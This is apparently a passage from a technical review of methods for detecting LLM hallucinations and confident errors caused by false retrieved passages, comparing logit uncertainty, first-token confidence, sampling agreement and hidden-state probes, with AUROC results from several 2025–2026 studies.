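With two conflicting health pages, the correct answer is at least in the prompt. But a search tool can also return a single false passage, and then the model can get the correct answer only from its training. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) measured how such passages change a model's uncertainty and trained classifiers on hidden states to detect wrong answers.

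In the paper's opening example, the question is who the president of the United States is. Without a passage, Qwen2.5-7B answers "Joe Biden", which was correct when its training ended. When the prompt includes the invented claim that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the model answers "Oliver Trump", with higher logits than it had without the passage.

### Uncertainty from logits

The main experiment used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two collections of factual questions with supporting passages. Zhou, Medina and Chawla asked each question with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a false one that GPT-4.1 mini had written. They sampled 15 answers per condition from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9B, a model specialized in Arabic. For most questions, nearly all the answers were right when the passage was correct and almost none were when it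 was false.

To measure uncertainty, they took the K highest logits for each token of an answer, a_1 to a_K, and treated each logit as an amount of evidence. With a_0 as the sum of these logits,

epistemic uncertainty = K / (sum of (a_k + 1))

aleatoric uncertainty = −(sum of (a_k / a_0) × (ψ(a_k + 1) − ψ(a_0 + 1)))

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Epistemic uncertainty is high when there is little total evidence, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when the evidence is evenly divided. An invented example with two logits shows that neither behaves like a token probability.

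| Two highest logits | Probability of the first | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 0.99995 | 0.063 | 0.62 |
| 30 and 20 | 0.99995 | 0.038 | 0.66 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 0.68 |

Adding 10 to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is lower when both logits are 20 than when they are 20 and 10, so it can fail to show that "Napolitano" and "Mattarella" are nearly tied. Aleatoric uncertainty rises when the second logit goes from 10 to 20, but only from 0.62 to 0.68.

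### Why false passages produce confident errors

Zhou, Medina and Chawla studied questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with a false one. For each answer, they averaged the ten lowest epistemic scores among its tokens. With the false passage, uncertainty became lower and less varied, most strongly in Gemma and least in Fanar. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, it stayed about the same. Uncertainty should have risen if the models had detected that the passage contradicted what they had learned in training.

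The prompt told the models to answer only from the supplied passages. A model that repeated the false name was following instructions and would be expected to give that name a high probability. Confidence here measures how well an answer fits the prompt, so it can be high even when the answer is false.

The design may exaggerate the effect. "Mostly right" meant more than 60% correct answers and "mostly wrong" meant less than 40%, so the comparison left out questions on which a model wavered between its memory and the passage. The models were also told to be as concise as possible when there was no passage, but could use up to 15 words and had to cite the source when there was one. Longer answers have more tokens from which to pick the ten lowest scores, which lowers the average even if the model is no more confident.

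In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) found conditions under which low probability does indicate an error. They measured *perplexity*, which is 2 if every token of the answer has a probability of 0.5 and rises as the tokens become less probable. They had models write answers containing one detail, such as a date, that the retrieved text did not support. Perplexity separated these from supported answers of similar length with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across four models and two datasets.

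For errors that models made on their own when they received only one passage, the AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200 in two combinations of model and dataset, though the second figure is based on only seven supported answers. At these values, unsupported answers usually looked *less* uncertain than supported ones. The passage often lacked the decisive fact, and the models confidently filled the gap from memory. With a second passage, both AUROCs rose to about 0.75.

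Even a perfect detector of unsupported claims would accept "Oliver Trump", because the passage supports that answer. Perplexity can help when a model departs from a good passage, but it can't show that a passage is false.

### Confidence in the first answer token

Averaging over a whole answer can dilute the moment at which the model chooses a name. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, therefore used only the first token of the actual answer, skipping introductory text such as "Answer:". They took the 100 most probable tokens at that point, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated

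first-token confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

where H is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

This score had an average AUROC of 0.820 across two sets of trivia questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Sampling ten more answers and checking how many agree in meaning with the original requires much more computation and reached 0.793. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number gave 0.700.

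| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.887 | 0.842 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | 0.794 | 0.727 | 0.772 |

The score's advantage over sampling was statistically significant in three of the six cases, so it is fair to say that the score performs as well as sampling and takes much less compute. But the models answered these questions from memory, without a passage. Gabriel and Wang warn that the score is not expected to catch falsehoods to which a model gives a high probability, and false passages produce this kind of error.

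When a prompt contains competing values, a tie between two names gives a score of 0.85, which looks high, so a developer would need to choose the threshold using similar prompts. Also, if the values are "Maria Rossi" and "Maria Bianchi", the model can be certain of the first token while still undecided between the two people.

### A conflict can raise entropy without revealing the answer

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) created conflicts among worked examples. In one task, a question mark stands for an unknown arithmetic operation. Three examples, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", imply addition, while a fourth, "7 ? 2 = 5", implies subtraction. The model must then solve "6 ? 3", and the correct operation is the one most examples follow.

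A single false example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across four models and two tasks. When it changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer used the false example's operation 81% of the time.

The false example also made Qwen3-4B less certain while it reasoned. Average entropy over the tokens of its written reasoning rose from 0.0952 to 0.1161 nats. The standard deviations were 0.0239 and 0.0217, so the two groups overlap considerably. If these figures describe individual prompts and the scores are roughly normal, entropy would distinguish conflicting from consistent prompts with an AUROC of about 0.74.

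However, entropy cannot identify the right operation, because it stays the same if addition and subtraction swap probabilities. The comparison was also between prompts with and without a false example, so it does not show that entropy was higher on wrong answers.

Linear probes in the same study could detect both operations in the hidden states. But Jiao and colleagues trained each probe to detect whether an operation appeared in *any* of the examples, so a probe for subtraction should respond the same way to a single false example as to four examples of subtraction. Such probes can show which competing rules are present, but not which one most of the examples support.

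### Classifiers on hidden states

Trained detectors may do better than raw uncertainty because a classifier can use information in the hidden states that the output probabilities do not reflect. Zhou, Medina and Chawla trained linear classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct. Some used the hidden state at the answer's last token, and others used the hidden state at a token chosen for its high or low epistemic uncertainty. Another version averaged the hidden states of several tokens, such as the last token and the five with the lowest uncertainty.

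The table compares two of these probes with three simpler methods. "Self-assessment" means asking the model whether its answer is true, and "logit uncertainty" is the product of the epistemic and aleatoric scores. All figures are AUROCs.

| Model and questions | Mean log-probability | Self-assessment | Logit uncertainty | Probe, last token | Probe, averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar, TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.530 | 0.541 | 0.706 | 0.734 |
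| Fanar, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.672 | 0.683 | 0.739 | 0.765 |
| Fanar, Math | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.666 | 0.790 | 0.833 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.642 | 0.794 | 0.761 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.773 | 0.812 | 0.786 |
| Qwen, Math | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.565 | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.489 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.631 | 0.611 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
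| Gemma, Math | 0.683 | 0.779 | 0.791 | 0.834 | 0.786 |

The probes helped most on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. There, the averaged-token probe had a mean AUROC of 0.743 across the three models, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. On TriviaQA, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.790 and 0.785.

Over all nine rows, the averaged-token probe ties with the last-token probe at 0.768, although Zhou, Medina and Chawla describe the averaged-token probe as the best overall and reported the best of several ways to choose its tokens. The hidden states clearly added information, but selecting tokens by uncertainty added little or nothing. These scores appear to come from questions without passages, so they don't show that a probe would catch the errors that false passages cause.

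A detector for long documents gave a larger improvement over raw logits. In *UT-ACA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B reads only a few blocks of a long text at each step, and the system fetches more when a detector flags the next token as uncertain. The training data were fictional biographies. A second language model labeled each generated token as correct, part of an abstention, or invented, and people checked the labels. Abstention and invented tokens both counted as uncertain.

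| Method | Accuracy | Uncertain tokens flagged | Certain tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between the two highest logits | 55.54% | 48.09% | 60.93% |
| Spread of the ten highest logits | 57.43% | 35.66% | 73.19% |
| Two-class classifier with hidden states | 70.85% | 74.45% | 68.25% |
| Full detector | 83.43% | 89.71% | 81.27% |

The logit margin was less accurate here than a program that called every token certain. That program would have been right about 58% of the time, since the margin's figures imply that about 42% of the tokens were uncertain. One reason the margin did poorly is that models can write "unknown" with high confidence, which gives an abstention a large margin. Another is that two near-synonyms can have almost equal logits when either would be fine.

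The full detector combines the margin with a vector from the model's last attention layer and a small network that retains information about earlier tokens. A version with only the vector reached 78.95%, so most of the improvement came from the model's internal state. But the tokens were uncertain because the model had access to too little of the text, whereas a model that returns an old value usually has the current one in its context.

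### Comparing the probe's answer with the model's

The best case for internal error detection comes from prompts that contain the correct value. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, listed eight random pairs of nouns and action words, added 64 random tokens, and asked for the action paired with one noun. They trained a linear probe to name the correct action from the hidden state just before the answer, then compared its choice with the model's:

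score = probe's confidence if the two agree, or −(probe's confidence) if they disagree

If the probe gives "Mattarella" a probability of 0.8 and the model answers "Napolitano", the score is −0.8. The score needs the minus sign because a probe can output a high probability when the model's answer is wrong.

Across 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, the score's AUROC averaged 0.079 higher than that of the model's logit margin (95% interval 0.036 to 0.126). The probe's confidence alone was no better than the margin. The score's AUROC was only 0.025 higher than that of output entropy, with an interval that includes zero, so a probe may not be worth training if token probabilities are available.

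Guo and colleagues' probe for the current value should work well in the same way on the preference dialogues. When the probe is right, it disagrees with the model if and only if the model is wrong. The probe was right on 91.2% of Qwen's answers, so using disagreement to flag errors would have correctly classified at least that share. A rule that called every answer wrong would have been correct on 61%.

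Ravulapalli and colleagues also used the probe to correct answers. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the hidden state towards the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by an average of 16.8 percentage points, though in Qwen2.5-1.5B more than a third of the originally correct answers became wrong. Unlike Guo and colleagues' steering, this method doesn't require the experimenter to know the answer to the new question.

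The probe lost most of its power when a later instruction replaced one of the pairs. On wrong answers in this version, its accuracy was close to guessing among the listed actions, with 31% in Pythia-1.4B compared with 64% in the main task. Stating in the prompt that later instructions replace earlier ones did not help. Guo and colleagues also had trouble reading the current value from a small Pythia model late in a conversation, but their probe worked well on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Model size may explain the difference, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

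### Errors that repeat in every sample

Many systems estimate uncertainty without access to the model's internals by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, gives an example where this fails. The question asks which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search component focused on Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong answer, "Ramesses II", all five times.

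Resampling changes the random choice of words, but the retrieved evidence may stay the same. If that evidence leads the model to the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all five samples agree on it in 59% of cases, and all 20 samples in 12%. At 99%, the figures are 95% and 82%. Extra samples are therefore much better at exposing an error when the model repeats it less consistently.

Julka compared ordinary passage retrieval with a system that first looks up entities in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. With five samples per question, 59% of the errors with ordinary retrieval and 42% with the knowledge graph showed no disagreement among the samples. A method that uses only disagreement could not have distinguished these errors from unanimous correct answers. On one dataset, 68% of the errors with ordinary retrieval still showed no disagreement after 20 samples.

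A model can also be firmly wrong when it has good passages, so Julka treats the percentages as upper limits on the errors caused by bad retrieval. In the Osireion case, a separate check found that the retrieved passages contradicted the answer. Checks of the samples, the passages and the graph all indicated low risk for only 7.7% of the answers. Of those, 91.9% were correct, compared with 69.7% of all answers.

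First-token confidence and probes need only one run, so they don't depend on samples disagreeing. But first-token confidence has a similar weakness, because a model that gives the same wrong name in 99% of samples will usually also assign a very high probability to the start of that name.

### What a trained detector may have learned

A probe can detect errors based on how hard a question is or what kind of task it belongs to, and the detector behind Han and colleagues' abstention score may have done this.

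Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, demonstrated the problem on RAGTruth, a widely used collection of answers in which people marked unsupported claims. Llama-2-7B made unsupported claims in 86% of answers that turned structured data into text, compared with 52% and 46% in the other two tasks, question answering and summarization. A rule that flagged every structured-data answer and no others had an AUROC of 0.712. Four published detectors scored between 0.704 and 0.746.

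A linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the model's hidden states, so a detector could easily have learned to use the task as a shortcut. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another set of questions, the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. This makes very high scores on a single dataset hard to interpret, such as the 0.997 or more that *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which also uses RAGTruth, acknowledges that its training and test answers share one annotation convention, so the probe could score well by tracking that convention rather than support from the text.

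Some detectors do transfer when the new conditions differ less from those they were trained on. In *HACK* (2025), moving a probe to a different prompt setting reduced its performance by less than 5%. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text also detected invented content in text from other models. Ravulapalli and colleagues froze their probes and changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of filler. The disagreement score still beat the logit margin after each change in all six models tested, by an average of 0.100. When they changed two things at once, the disagreement score fell below the logit margin in one model.

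There is weaker evidence that the other detectors in this section transfer across datasets. Ansari and Agrahari's perplexity score, which needs no training, fell to an average AUROC of 0.584 on RAGTruth's question-answering task. Zhou, Li and colleagues reused their biography detector on three other benchmarks without retraining it. At the largest reading budget, answer quality stayed close to that of a fixed-budget system while the model read less text, but they did not measure how accurately the detector flagged uncertain tokens on those benchmarks. Zhou, Medina and Chawla trained their detector on 70% of their labeled data and tested it on the other 30%, but did not test it across datasets.

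In Zhou, Medina and Chawla's data, GPT-4.1 mini wrote all the false passages, while the correct ones came from the original datasets. This difference would make a shortcut especially easy to learn. A detector trained on both kinds of passage could score very well by recognizing GPT-4.1 mini's style, without comparing the passage with the tested model's stored knowledge. An experimenter could rule this out by having GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the correct passages too, then testing the detector on new questions and on false passages written by people.
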